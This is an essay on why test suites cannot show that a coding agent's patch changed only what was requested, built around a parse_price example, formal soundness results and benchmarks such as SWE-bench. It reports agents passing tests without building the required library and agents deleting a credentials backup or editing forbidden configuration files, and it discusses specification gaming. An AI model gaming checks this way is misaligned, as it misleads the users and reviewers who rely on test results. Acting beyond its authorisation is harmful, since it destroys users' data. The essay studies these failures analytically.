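# Why tests cannot show that an agent's code change did only what was asked

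## A request, a code change and its tests

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on other software. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has a change to return. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Since the agent may edit code that the user has never read, users and researchers check its work largely by running tests, which are short programs that call the changed code and compare what it does with what it should do.

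Such tests can give good evidence that the agent fixed the fault the user reported, but much weaker evidence that it changed nothing else. The reasons are more fundamental than a shortage of tests.

### From the request to the patch

The request is the message in which a user gives the agent its task, plus any materials that come with it, such as a bug report or a file of project conventions. The intent is what the user wants the changed program to do and not do. The intent nearly always covers more than the request, because nobody writes down everything they would object to.

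*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next inside Codex. The agent assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools it can use, any instructions specific to the user or project, a note on the current directory and, at the end, the user's message. It sends this prompt to the model, which either writes a reply or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the agent runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool calls. By then the agent may have made hundreds of calls. Its main product is often the edited code on the user's machine, and the closing message does little more than mark the end of the work.

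A coding agent uses tests both to find out what is wrong and to decide whether it has finished. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early account of such a system, lists among the agent's subtasks finding the lines that cause an issue and writing or modifying tests to reproduce the issue or verify the fix. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session of this kind stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Claude can base that judgment only on its own understanding of the task.

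The agent produces a patch, a list of lines to add, change or remove. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) uses R for a codebase, which is a set of files, X for a patch, and R ∘ X for the codebase with the patch applied. On GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, a developer submits a patch as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

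### Tests, oracles and specifications

A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the outcome, which may be a returned value or an error. The result of running test s on codebase R, written exec(s, R), is either P for pass or F for fail. The test fails if running it throws an error, including one from a false assertion, and passes otherwise. The verdict therefore depends on what the test's author chose to assert.

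An oracle is whatever decides if an observed outcome is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues survey the research on finding oracles in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, and note that where no automated oracle exists, a human has to determine if the behaviour is correct. For program repair, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, list an existing assertion, a newly written test of a requirement, a reference implementation and a reviewer's judgement as possible oracles. They caution that running more tests samples more behaviour but does not by itself verify that the expected outcomes are right.

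The expected outcomes have to come from a specification, which states the permitted outcomes for some inputs. A request determines a specification even if nobody writes it out. If a user asks that a calendar program accept dates in the form "2026-10-07", the request determines what should happen to dates in that form, but not to any other string. The behaviour that the request determines is the original specification, as distinct from any fuller specification the agent may adopt while it works.

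Unlike a test of the requested change, a regression test checks that behaviour which worked before a change still works after it. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) describes the aim of regression testing as confidence that changes do not harm existing behaviour. Yoo and Harman also observe that suites grow as software evolves, until running all of the tests often takes too many resources. So even in a well-tested project, someone has to choose which old behaviour to check.

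### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Most published measurements of coding agents' performance use a combination of these two kinds of test. The model for this is the benchmark *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Further filtering left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the issue text and the codebase from before the fix, and has to return a patch without seeing the tests.

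To score the patch, the evaluation script restores the old codebase, adds the test changes from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. It then consults two lists, which Jimenez and colleagues compiled by running the same tests before and after the developers' own fix:

- FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They show if the patch deals with the issue.
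- PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that passed both before and after. They are the regression tests.

A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. Every task has at least one test on the first list, and 40% have two or more, so in most tasks a single test checks whether the issue is resolved. A median of 51 other tests check that earlier functionality still works. The average issue is 195 words long, but the average codebase has 438,000 lines, so 51 tests are few for programs of this size.

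In one task, a test of the first kind follows the request very closely. A user of the algebra library SymPy reported that its function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The added test calls `kernS` on exactly that text and asserts that it returns the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good task. OpenAI had asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, and the reviewers of this one gave the test the best possible grade because they judged that it would accept any valid solution. Reviewers graded two things, the clarity of the issue and the risk that tests reject valid patches. They could use a free-text field to report that a test was too easy to satisfy.

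The same review flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified problem statements, which gives some idea of how often requests leave out details. The figure is on the high side, since three people looked at each task and one serious objection was enough to flag it. OpenAI itself called the filtering probably overzealous. Still, these were real issues that developers had written for one another and managed to resolve.

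The second list protects against unrequested changes, but less completely than the median of 51 suggests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. Tests elsewhere in the project don't run, even if the patch breaks something they cover.

SWE-bench has lost much of its standing as a measure of the best models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave up the 500-task subset that its own review had produced. Engineers had found material faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and all the frontier models it examined had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal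 from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were also broken.

Later benchmarks still use this method, however. SWE-Bench Pro also requires a patch to pass new tests without breaking existing functionality. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), which evaluates agents built on models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, reports the fraction of failing tests that a patch makes pass and the fraction of passing tests that still pass afterwards. If a task has no previously passing tests, the benchmark sets the second fraction to 1, so a patch gets full marks for preserving old behaviour even though no test checked it.

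The faults OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro fell mainly into four groups: tests stricter than the prompt, prompts that omit requirements that the tests check, misleading prompts, and tests that check too little of the requested feature to catch an incomplete fix. None of these groups covers a patch that implements the whole requested feature but also changes something else.

### The parse_price example

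A very small program is enough to show such a patch. Suppose that an online shop has a function, `parse_price`, which turns the text of a price into a number. It accepts digits with an optional decimal point and raises an error on anything else:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]+(\.[0-9]+)?", text):
        raise ValueError("not a price: " + text)
    return float(text)
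```

A user tells a coding agent that `parse_price` fails on prices with thousands commas, such as "1,200", and asks for a fix. The agent rewrites the function so that it deletes every character except digits and the point, and returns 0 if nothing is left:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    kept = re.sub(r"[^0-9.]", "", text)
    return float(kept) if kept else 0
```

The new version is shorter than the old one, and it does cure the complaint. Its effect on eight inputs is as follows.

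| Input | Before the change | After the change | Test in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1200" | 1200 | 1200 | yes |
| "12.50" | 12.5 | 12.5 | yes |
| "1,200" | error | 1200 | yes |
| "12,500.75" | error | 12500.75 | no |
| "-5" | error | 5 | no |
| "abc12" | error | 12 | no |
| "" (empty) | error | 0 | no |
| "1.200,00" | error | 1.2 | no |

The last input is twelve hundred as a German or Spanish supplier would write it, with a point separating the thousands and a comma before the decimals.

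All three tests in the suite pass. Under the SWE-bench scheme, the "1,200" test must go from failing to passing, and the "1200" and "12.50" tests must keep passing, so the task counts as solved. The suite is small, but its bias towards well-behaved inputs is fairly common. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include writing tests, found that agents mainly test happy paths, where everything goes as it should, and leave out assertions about what should not happen.

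A narrower fix would have accepted commas only where they separate groups of three digits, removed them, and raised the old error on everything else. That version gives the same outcomes as the agent's in the first four rows and keeps the error in the last four. It also passes all three tests, so the test results don't show which version the agent wrote.

The change matters a lot to a program that calls `parse_price`, such as a nightly job that imports suppliers' price lists. The job calls the function on each row and, if the function raises an error, sets the row aside for a clerk. Before the change, the last four inputs in the table all reached the clerk. Now "-5", which a supplier meant as a credit, goes into the catalogue as a price of 5, and an article code in the wrong column becomes a price of 12. The row with no price becomes a free product, and the 1,200-euro item goes on sale for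 1.20 euros.

No log records any of this, and the clerk finds an empty queue in the morning, which looks like good news. The import job relied on the function's errors, but the patch doesn't change that job, so a colleague who reviews the patch sees one tidy function and no sign of the dependency.

This also happens with real patches. Wang and colleagues describe one for SymPy's `Point2D`, which represents a point in the plane and is supposed to reject imaginary coordinates. A user reported that with automatic evaluation switched off, it rejected the point (1, 2) with an error about imaginary coordinates, though both coordinates are real. The agent CodeStory made the function skip the check whenever evaluation is off. This removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let through a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers repaired the check instead, so their version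 accepts (1, 2) and still raises the error for the imaginary point.

The obvious reply is that somebody should have written more tests. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain. One more case, asserting that "-5" raises an error, would have caught the agent's patch.

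But whoever adds that test needs an oracle to determine the correct result, and the request doesn't provide one because it concerns only commas used as thousands separators. The old program raised an error on "-5", but its behavior isn't a reliable oracle, because it raised the same error on "1,200", where the user wanted the error removed. Another user, tired of failed imports, might have been glad to have a few more of those errors removed. This leaves open whether the suite is too small or lacks something that no test of the request could supply.

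## What a passing test suite proves

A few definitions and two short proofs are enough to decide whether the `parse_price` suite's only problem is that it is too small. The definitions also give a precise meaning to "correct", which people use loosely when describing patches.

### Conformance, soundness and exhaustiveness

We can treat a program p as a function that gives one outcome p(x) for each input x. A specification S consists of a domain D(S), the set of inputs it covers, and a non-empty set S(x) of permitted outcomes for each input x in D(S). S(x) may hold a single outcome, as it does for "1,200", or many. For example, a request for "any free seat on the flight" permits as many outcomes as there are free seats. S permits every outcome for inputs outside D(S).

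A program p *conforms* to S if p(x) ∈ S(x) for every x in D(S). What p does with inputs outside D(S) does not affect whether it conforms.

A test is a pair (x, A), where x is an input and A is the set of outcomes that the test accepts. The program passes if p(x) ∈ A. In the "1,200" test, A holds only the number 1200. If a lazier author had asserted merely that the function returns a number, A would hold every number. A suite is a set of tests, and a program passes the suite if it passes each test in it. Two properties relate suites to specifications:

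- A suite is *sound* for S if every program that conforms to S passes it.
- A suite is *exhaustive* for S if every program that passes it conforms to S.

A single test is sound if the suite containing only that test is sound. Failing a sound test therefore proves that a program violates S, but passing a sound suite proves that it conforms to S only if the suite is also exhaustive.

Unsound tests, which reject correct programs, are common. OpenAI found tests in SWE-Bench Pro that are "stricter than the prompt", and these are unsound for the specification that the prompt determines. Wu and colleagues explain that such tests can arise because a test that accompanies the developers' fix may depend on that fix's interface or the wording of its error message. A different patch can then resolve the issue and still fail the test.

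A suite that includes the test (x, S(x)) for every x in D(S) is both sound and exhaustive, but it can be too large to run. There are almost a trillion comma-separated whole numbers from "1,000" to "999,999,999,999", and a machine running a million tests a second would need more than eleven days to test them all. Prices in this form have no upper limit, so the complete suite is infinite.

### Two results about sound tests

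Result 1: a program that conforms to S passes every sound test for S.

Let p be a program that conforms to S, and let t be a sound test for S. By definition, every program that conforms to S passes t, so p passes t. This holds regardless of how many tests there are, who wrote them or whether the agent could see them.

**Result 2.** If two programs p and q give the same output for every input in D(S), then they pass exactly the same sound tests for S.

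To prove this, we first show that if a sound test (x, A) has an input outside D(S), then A must contain every outcome. Suppose A excluded some outcome y. We could take any program that conforms to S and add a line at the top that gives y whenever the input is x. The altered program would still conform, because x is outside D(S), but it would fail the test, which contradicts soundness. So p and q both pass any sound test whose input is outside D(S). If the input is in D(S), p and q give the same outcome, so the test accepts both or rejects both.

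Result 2 holds even if neither program conforms, in which case they fail exactly the same sound tests. It also holds for suites of any size, including the infinite, exhaustive one.

### What this means for parse_price

The user asked for prices with thousands commas. On a strict reading, D(S) is the set of strings in which commas separate groups of three digits, with or without decimals, and the permitted outcome is the number without the commas. Of the eight inputs in the table, only "1,200" and "12,500.75" are in D(S).

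On that reading, two of the three tests in the suite are not sound for the request. A version of `parse_price` that accepted only prices with commas would conform to S but fail the tests for "1200" and "12.50". Those tests belong to a larger specification, S⁺, that also covers the plain prices the function accepted before. In general, each regression test requires the program to keep a piece of its old behaviour in addition to meeting the request.

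S⁺ covers the first four rows of the table. The agent's version and the narrower fix both conform to S⁺, so by Result 1 both pass every sound test for it. They also give the same outcome for every plain price and every price with proper commas, so by Result 2 no sound test for S⁺ can distinguish them. The four inputs in the table on which they differ are outside the domain of S⁺.

An extra test asserting that "-5" raises an error would have caught the agent's patch. That test is unsound for S⁺, because the patch conforms to S⁺ and fails it. The test might still be excellent, and the shop would have been glad of it. But its author would have had to add "-5" to the domain, with an error as the only permitted outcome, and neither the request nor the existing tests contain that decision about what the function should do.

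All this depends on which inputs D(S) includes. If the user had added "anything else should still raise an error", or if the project's conventions had required `parse_price` to reject negative numbers, then "-5" would have been in D(S). The agent's patch would have violated the specification, and an ordinary sound test would have exposed it. A user may also feel that the request implied such a requirement without stating it, which raises the question of frame conditions, which state what a change must leave as it was.

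### The same point in conformance-testing theory

The definitions above suit a function that takes an input and returns an outcome. Many programs keep state, so the right response depends on what happened earlier. Jan Tretmans developed a theory of testing for these programs around a relation called ioco (input-output conformance). It allows partial specifications and leaves the same gap.

In this theory a specification s is a labelled transition system: a collection of states, with labelled steps leading from one to another. Each label is either an input, which the tester or environment supplies, or an output, which the system produces. A trace is a sequence of labels that the system can go through. The theory also treats the absence of any output as an observation, so a trace can record that the system stayed quiet, and a specification can rule out a program that hangs. If out(i after σ)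 stands for everything that an implementation i might output after the trace σ, the relation is:

i ioco s if and only if, for every trace σ of s, out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).

*Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that after any sequence found in the specification, the implementation may output only what the specification permits at that point. This condition has the same form as conformance for simple functions, with "for every trace of s" in place of "for every x in D(S)". The subset sign allows for programs that may respond differently from one run to the next.

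In this theory, the implementation must accept every input at any time, but the specification need not provide for every input. *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) notes that this makes it easier to test against partial specifications. Suppose s has a step for the input "1,200" but none for "-5". A real program still has to do something when it receives "-5". But no trace of s begins with "-5", so the condition never applies to the outputs that follow it, and those outputs don't affect whether the implementation conforms.

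A program with memory can deviate further and still conform. Any longer sequence that begins with "-5" is also missing from s, so an implementation that has once received "-5" may answer "1,200" wrongly from then on. This can't happen with `parse_price`, which keeps no state between calls, but it could easily happen with a shopping basket or a login session if one unforeseen input left the program in a bad state.

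*Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* uses soundness in the same sense as before: a sound algorithm for generating tests never produces one that fails an implementation whose test runs accord with the specification. In the other direction, van den Bos, Janssen and Moerman (2018) show how to construct suites that are certain to detect every faulty implementation with up to a given number of states, provided that the tests run fairly, which means roughly that repeated runs eventually bring out each response the implementation can give. No ordinary project's test suite has such a guarantee. Even in this theorem, "faulty" means "violates ioco". An implementation that misbehaves only after inputs the specification leaves out isn't faulty in this sense, so the theorem does not guarantee that the suite will detect it.

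### Where the accepted outcomes come from

Whoever writes a test needs a source for the set A. Elaine Weyuker observed in 1982 that much of the testing literature assumed an oracle was available in theory and in practice, though in many cases it is too hard to obtain one. An example is a program written because nobody knew the answer. The difficulty with "-5" is different, because the candidates are clearly −5, 5 and an error, but nobody has decided which is right.

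Barr and colleagues survey automated oracles, including models, specifications, contracts written into the code and metamorphic testing, which checks how the outcomes of several runs relate to one another. These can save a great deal of work, but someone still has to decide which inputs they apply to. For example, one metamorphic rule is that removing the commas from a price must not change the result. Both versions of `parse_price` satisfy this rule for properly written prices. If a tester carelessly applied it to all strings, the agent's version, which caused the trouble, would still pass, while the narrower fix would fail because it rejects "1,2" but accepts "12".

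Testers can also derive the expected outcomes from something that already exists. EPFL, in an online summary of the subject, gives regression suites as an example of such a derived oracle, because they rest on the assumption that an earlier version's results are a guide to the right ones. The summary also points out that formal specifications rely on abstraction and that no model captures all of a system's behaviour. So a written specification extends D(S), usually by a lot, but D(S) still has a boundary.

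Barr and colleagues point out that a person who judges outcomes without an automated oracle can draw on informal specifications, expectations, norms and facts about the field. The clerk at the shop, for example, knows that a supplier who writes "-5" means a credit. A tester needs that knowledge, but it comes from the clerk's experience of suppliers, not from the request, so a test based on it checks a fuller specification than the one the agent received.

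A developer's own fix isn't a neutral standard either. Wu and colleagues note that two valid patches may handle unspecified inputs differently, so an evaluation should distinguish between different behaviour and an incorrect patch. They say a difference from the developer's fix is the strongest evidence that a patch is wrong when the input meets the task's preconditions and the expected behaviour follows from the requirement (in the notation used here, when x is in D(S)).

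### Limits of sampling

Some bad patches pass because the suite tests too few of the inputs the specification covers. Suppose the agent had removed only the first comma in each price. The function would handle "1,200" and "12,500.75" correctly but raise an error on "1,200,000". The specification covers that input and the right answer follows from the request, so adding a valid test for it would expose the fault.

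Weak assertions cause a similar problem. Wu and colleagues point out that a test can run a changed line without checking the behaviour that the line affects, so full coverage of the changed code is a poor measure of how many mistakes the tests would catch. The remedy is to tighten the assertions, which shrinks A towards S(x). A suite is exhaustive only when it rejects every forbidden outcome for every input in D(S). That generally requires both more inputs and tighter assertions, and for most programs no suite achieves it in practice.

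### Limits of observation

Other bad patches get through because a test checks only some properties of a program. A test that checks a returned value doesn't show how long the function took, whether it also overwrote a file or whether anyone else could maintain the code. Sometimes the test harness itself is flawed. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of early automated repair systems, which found that some harnesses checked only weak proxies for the program's output. In the PHP experiments, the patched PHP interpreter was even used to help decide whether its own tests passed.

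*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examines a case where an agent could pass almost every test without delivering what the task required. The Microsoft researchers gave GitHub's Copilot CLI a working data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components. The table used the web framework React, and the agent had to rebuild it in Angular, another framework, as a library of reusable parts. The task file explicitly required that the parts be built as standalone building blocks and "not as monolithic demos".

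The researchers scored the result with 222 tests that operate a web page in a browser and check that the new table behaves like the old one. They report that the suite is sound, because a correct rebuild passes all 222 tests, as the original does, but that it tests only part of what full equivalence would require. A browser can test a component only when a page displays it, so the tests ran against a demo application that was supposed to use the library.

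Nine of the 18 runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and nine used GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run the tests any number of times and see their names and whether each passed, but not their code. In half of these 12, the agent had instructions to use the tests as a development aid and not as the goal.

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. Of the 12 runs with access, one never ran the suite and ended with a real library and a score of 161. The other 11 scored 221 or 222. In four of these, all using Claude, the demo relied on the library for the four functions the researchers audited: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid by keyboard. In the other seven, the demo contained its own copy of at least one of these functions, and the corresponding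 part of the library was unused or absent. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single 1,758-line file and no library.

The researchers then checked their reading of the code by disabling parts of the libraries. They replaced the relevant method with one that does nothing and reran the tests for that function. The score stayed the same for all 12 library parts they had classed as unused. For three parts that the demos did use, the scores fell from 29 to 17, from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27. A Claude run and a GPT-5.5 run both scored 222 overall and passed all 29 tests for resizing columns, but disabling the library's resizing code broke 12 of those tests in the Claude run and none in the GPT-5.5 run.

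More tests that exercised only the demo would not have solved this, because the demo's private copy produced the right visible behaviour. Finding the missing library took an inspection of the source and an experiment on the code. Tests that attach to the library directly could also have found it. The researchers did something close to this for the six runs without access, writing a small host application around each delivered library. Each library needed its own host because every interface was different. Specifying the interface in advance would make this kind of testing easier.

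The study covers one task and two configurations of one product, with three runs for each combination of model and instructions, so Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. The study does show convincingly that a sound test suite can give nearly the same score to a working library and to no library.

### Limits of the specification

The agents in that experiment violated an explicit instruction. The task distinguished a library from a demo, although the tests didn't, so the researchers could call the result a failure once they had looked in the right place. The patch to `parse_price` violates neither the request nor the existing tests. Reading the source or comparing it with the old version can show that "-5" now gives 5. But S⁺ permits both outcomes, so no one can decide whether that is a fault until someone extends the specification.

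It can be hard to tell which limit applies to a real patch, such as the SymPy patch that let imaginary coordinates through. The user had complained that `Point2D` wrongly rejected the point (1, 2). If the request covered only points with real coordinates, a sound test for it could not have caught the patch. If the request implicitly required `Point2D` to keep rejecting imaginary coordinates, the patch broke the specification and the suite lacked a test for it. Most developers would probably choose the second reading, because a check that no longer rejects imaginary coordinates has not been fixed. They would be relying on their knowledge of the check's purpose, since the complaint was only about a point that the check should have accepted.

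## How an agent can assume a broader task than it was given

The agent that rewrote `parse_price` must have worked from some idea of what the function should do, and that idea covered more inputs than the request did. An agent's assumed specification, S′, is the specification it actually works from, whether stated or not. Broadening is the step from the original specification to an assumed one that covers more inputs.

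In the shop's case, S′ was roughly "accept any string that contains a number", so its domain is every string with at least one digit. For plain prices and prices with proper commas, S′ permits the same number as S⁺, the specification that combines the request with the existing tests. For any other string with a digit, S′ permits some number but not an error.

A reviewer has to infer S′ from the patch, the agent's reasoning or its closing message, and several guesses may fit. "Accept any string that contains a number" explains why "abc12" now gives 12, but not why the empty string gives 0. The agent may also have assumed that a blank field should never stop an import, or added a default out of habit.

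### Where the extra inputs come from

The most familiar reason an agent assumes a broader task is that the request is ambiguous. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) treats the prompt as a software requirement and names three kinds of ambiguity that cause the worst misreadings: what an "and" or "or" joins, what a word such as "it" refers to, and which part of a sentence a phrase belongs to. If the shop's user had asked for "prices with commas and currency signs", the agent would have had to guess whether to include "€12", which has a sign but no comma.

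*LHAW* (2026) separates this kind of ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings, from underspecification, where the request lacks information the agent needs to succeed. The missing decision about "-5" fits neither description well. The request is clear enough, and the agent can repair the commas without knowing anything about negative prices, so nothing prompts it to ask. Even when the wording is ambiguous, agents often don't ask. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents seek clarification, found that their most common failure with ambiguous terms in single-turn tasks was to pick a likely meaning and write the code. One example is an agent that always takes "clean up" to mean `dropna`, a command that deletes table rows with missing values.

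An agent can also assume a broader task when it tries to write a general fix. Users tend to report faults by example, so the agent has to decide what "1,200" is an example of. It might be a number with commas between groups of three digits, a number containing any punctuation, or any text containing digits. Programmers rightly dislike a fix that handles only the reported case. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for a solution that "works correctly for all valid inputs, not just the test cases". This instruction guards well against code written only to pass the tests, but the agent still has to decide which inputs are valid.

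Agents also broaden tasks by writing defensive code. According to the same Anthropic guide, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add abstractions and flexibility that nobody needs or requested. The guide suggests telling them not to write fallbacks for situations that can't happen. The 0 for an empty string is such a fallback. It removed an error that the import job relied on, even though it looks like a safety measure.

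*Adversarial Review* (2026) traces one such addition to a question asked during planning. The paper tests a set-up in which a reviewer and a critic, both language models, discuss the main agent's work. In this case, the agent was asked to add a `header_rows` argument to a table writer in the astronomy library astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if the user called `read()` separately. The critic did not reject this as out of scope, so the agent wrote a new `read()` method and also removed an existing class variable. The patch failed the benchmark's hidden tests, which a 24-line patch written without the reviewer and critic had passed.

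Finally, the agent may prefer a different program from the one requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that this model can add steps nobody requested or apply "its own judgment about what the task should be". The guide recommends instructing the model to mention a better approach in a sentence and then continue with the task as asked. An agent that prefers lenient parsers could make `parse_price` accept more formats even if the request was unambiguous.

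### More inputs, looser outcomes and extra actions

People also use "broadening" for two other departures from a request, and tests deal with them quite differently.

Here, a broader task is one whose specification covers more inputs. If S′ agrees with the original specification wherever the original applies, no sound test of the original can detect that the agent has adopted S′. The word "broader" is slightly misleading, because a specification that covers more inputs is harder to satisfy, so the agent gave itself a more demanding task than the user did. For example, the narrower fix to `parse_price` conforms to S⁺ but violates S′, because it raises an error on "-5".

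An agent can also loosen the outcome, keeping to the inputs in the request but permitting results that the request rules out. Suppose it decided that whole euros were close enough for large prices and dropped the cents from every price with a comma. Then "12,500.75" would give 12500, although the request permits only 12500.75. The shop's three tests would still pass, because their only price with a comma, "1,200", has no cents. But a sound test that checks the exact result for "12,500.75" would fail. If the agent considered dropped cents acceptable but never dropped any, the program would not violate the request, so there would be no violation to detect.

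Extra actions are those an agent takes beyond its task, such as editing or deleting other files. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an action as overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes the environment or reads from one of a list of sensitive places, such as the shell history. In one of their scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. The task-completion check passed because the junk was gone.

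Tests of a program's outcomes would not reveal the deleted backup. To find such actions, Qu and colleagues logged shell commands and the agent's internal file operations, and took snapshots of the file system before and after each run. They point out that a run that destroys credentials can still fully pass the usual coding benchmarks. Some extra actions do show up later. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which an agent changed core configuration files and caused a boot failure, despite the instruction "Do NOT modify any existing code".

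The finished program can also break a standing rule without changing the outputs that its tests check. In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), agents built a small number-guessing game that passed all 43 of its tests. A separate check against the stated goal still found three gaps. Two of them were rules that always had to hold, but no test would have failed if the program broke them. After the agents closed these gaps, the check found that a game with the same secret number every time would still have passed every test.

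### The argument, premise by premise

For broadening in the sense of more inputs, the case against relying on tests has four premises:

1. Every test in the suite is sound for the original specification S.
2. S does not cover the inputs on which the patch makes its unrequested changes.
3. S′ covers every input that S covers, and on those inputs it permits only outcomes that S permits.
4. The patch conforms to S′.

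The last two premises imply that the patch conforms to S, so by Result 1 it passes every test in the suite. The derivation doesn't use the premise about uncovered inputs, but that premise makes the conclusion interesting, because under it the patch contains changes that S neither requests nor forbids. In the shop's case S has to be S⁺, since two of the three tests check old behaviour.

Soundness fails when a test requires something the specification does not. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for the extreme case, in which tests contradict the task. One model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Another model translates the tests' assertions into Lean, with instructions not to repair or judge them. If the two conflict, Lean can verify a proof that any implementation that meets the specification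 will fail the test. This proves that the test conflicts with the generated specification, but the first model may have misread the task.

Many unsound tests require more than the specification does without contradicting it. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), in which agents write test suites from specifications, categorizes faulty expectations by whether the specification addresses the behaviour being tested. The test is at fault if a sentence addresses the behaviour but the expectation doesn't follow from it, while the specification is incomplete if no sentence addresses the behaviour. A test that requires "-5" to raise an error belongs to the second category, because no sentence in S⁺ addresses that behaviour.

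If the agent can see an unsound test, the test may become part of S′. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a generated test that typed into a web page before the page was ready, so the input was lost. No real user behaved like this, but the quirk became a requirement that the agent implemented.

The premise that the original specification doesn't cover these inputs is false if, for example, a project convention or an old regression test covers them. This is probably why the astropy patch failed. Its additions were not in the issue, but they seem to have affected behaviour that the hidden tests checked. An agent takes this risk whenever it changes more than it needs to, and a project with many regression tests will catch the extra changes more often.

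The premise that the task the agent assumes, S′, agrees with the task it was given, S, fails if the agent contradicts the request on an input the request covers or decides to leave some of those inputs out. It also fails if S′ allows outcomes on those inputs that S rules out.

The last premise fails when the agent makes a mistake carrying out its own plan. Tests can detect only some of these mistakes. A German supplier would write 1.2 million as "1.200.000,00". This string contains a number, so S′ requires `parse_price` to accept it. But the agent's version deletes the comma, leaving two points, and raises an error. The patch therefore violates even the specification that the agent assumed. No sound test for S⁺ can show that either, because S⁺ doesn't cover the string. The argument only requires the patch to conform to S′ on the inputs that S covers.

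### Doesn't every request ask for nothing else to change?

A developer might object that S is far too small, because anyone who asks for a fix to the commas is also implicitly asking for everything else to stay the same. On that view, the request did cover "-5", the agent got it wrong, and the premise about uncovered inputs is false for almost every real request.

This is largely right as an account of what users want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, says that requests should be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. While fixing one bug, Claude should point out others it notices but need not fix them. The document also lists standards that users would rarely think to mention, such as staying in the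 same programming language. By this measure, the agent read the `parse_price` request far too liberally, and conforming to S⁺ does not excuse its patch.

But the reply replaces the specification with a larger one, S*, that covers every string. S* keeps what the request says about prices with thousands commas and permits only the old outcome for all other strings. The agent's patch violates S*, which requires "-5" to raise an error. The argument above therefore no longer applies, and a sound test for S* could detect the violation.

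The shop's suite contains no such test. Its three tests are sound for S*, since any program that conforms to S* also conforms to S⁺, but the patch still passes them. Nobody wrote them to check that the rest of the function stayed the same.

Writing those tests would also require deciding where the exception for commas ends. The old function raised the same error on "1,200", on "-1,200" and on "12,00,000", which is how an Indian supplier would write 1.2 million. "Change nothing else" is a frame condition, which takes some care to state, and here it doesn't settle whether the user wanted the error removed for the last two. The developer is right that the patch went against what the user wanted, but the passing tests still provide no evidence either way.

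### Specification gaming and overfitting to tests

Broadening is easy to confuse with specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. Taken literally, this definition includes the patch to `parse_price`, because the patch passes all the tests and the user did not intend it.

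This patch differs from specification gaming, where the unintended action earns the score. The narrower fix passes the same three tests, so accepting "-5" didn't raise the agent's score, and the score doesn't explain the patch.

One of the paper's experiments shows how to check for this. The model plays a customer service agent who must send each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers simulate friendly and hostile customers, and measure how much more often the model leaves out the link for the hostile ones. A model that forgot the link equally often for both would score zero. One could give a coding agent the same request with and without visible tests. Gaming should become rarer when there are no tests to satisfy, but there is no reason to expect broadening to. Qu and colleagues make a similar distinction for extra actions, which they observe even where the agent has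 no reward to game.

Overfitting to tests is the opposite problem, in which a patch passes the given tests without fixing the bug. A version of `parse_price` with a special line for the exact text "1,200" would pass the shop's suite but raise an error on "1,300". Such a patch handles too few of the inputs the request covers, so adding sound tests will expose it.

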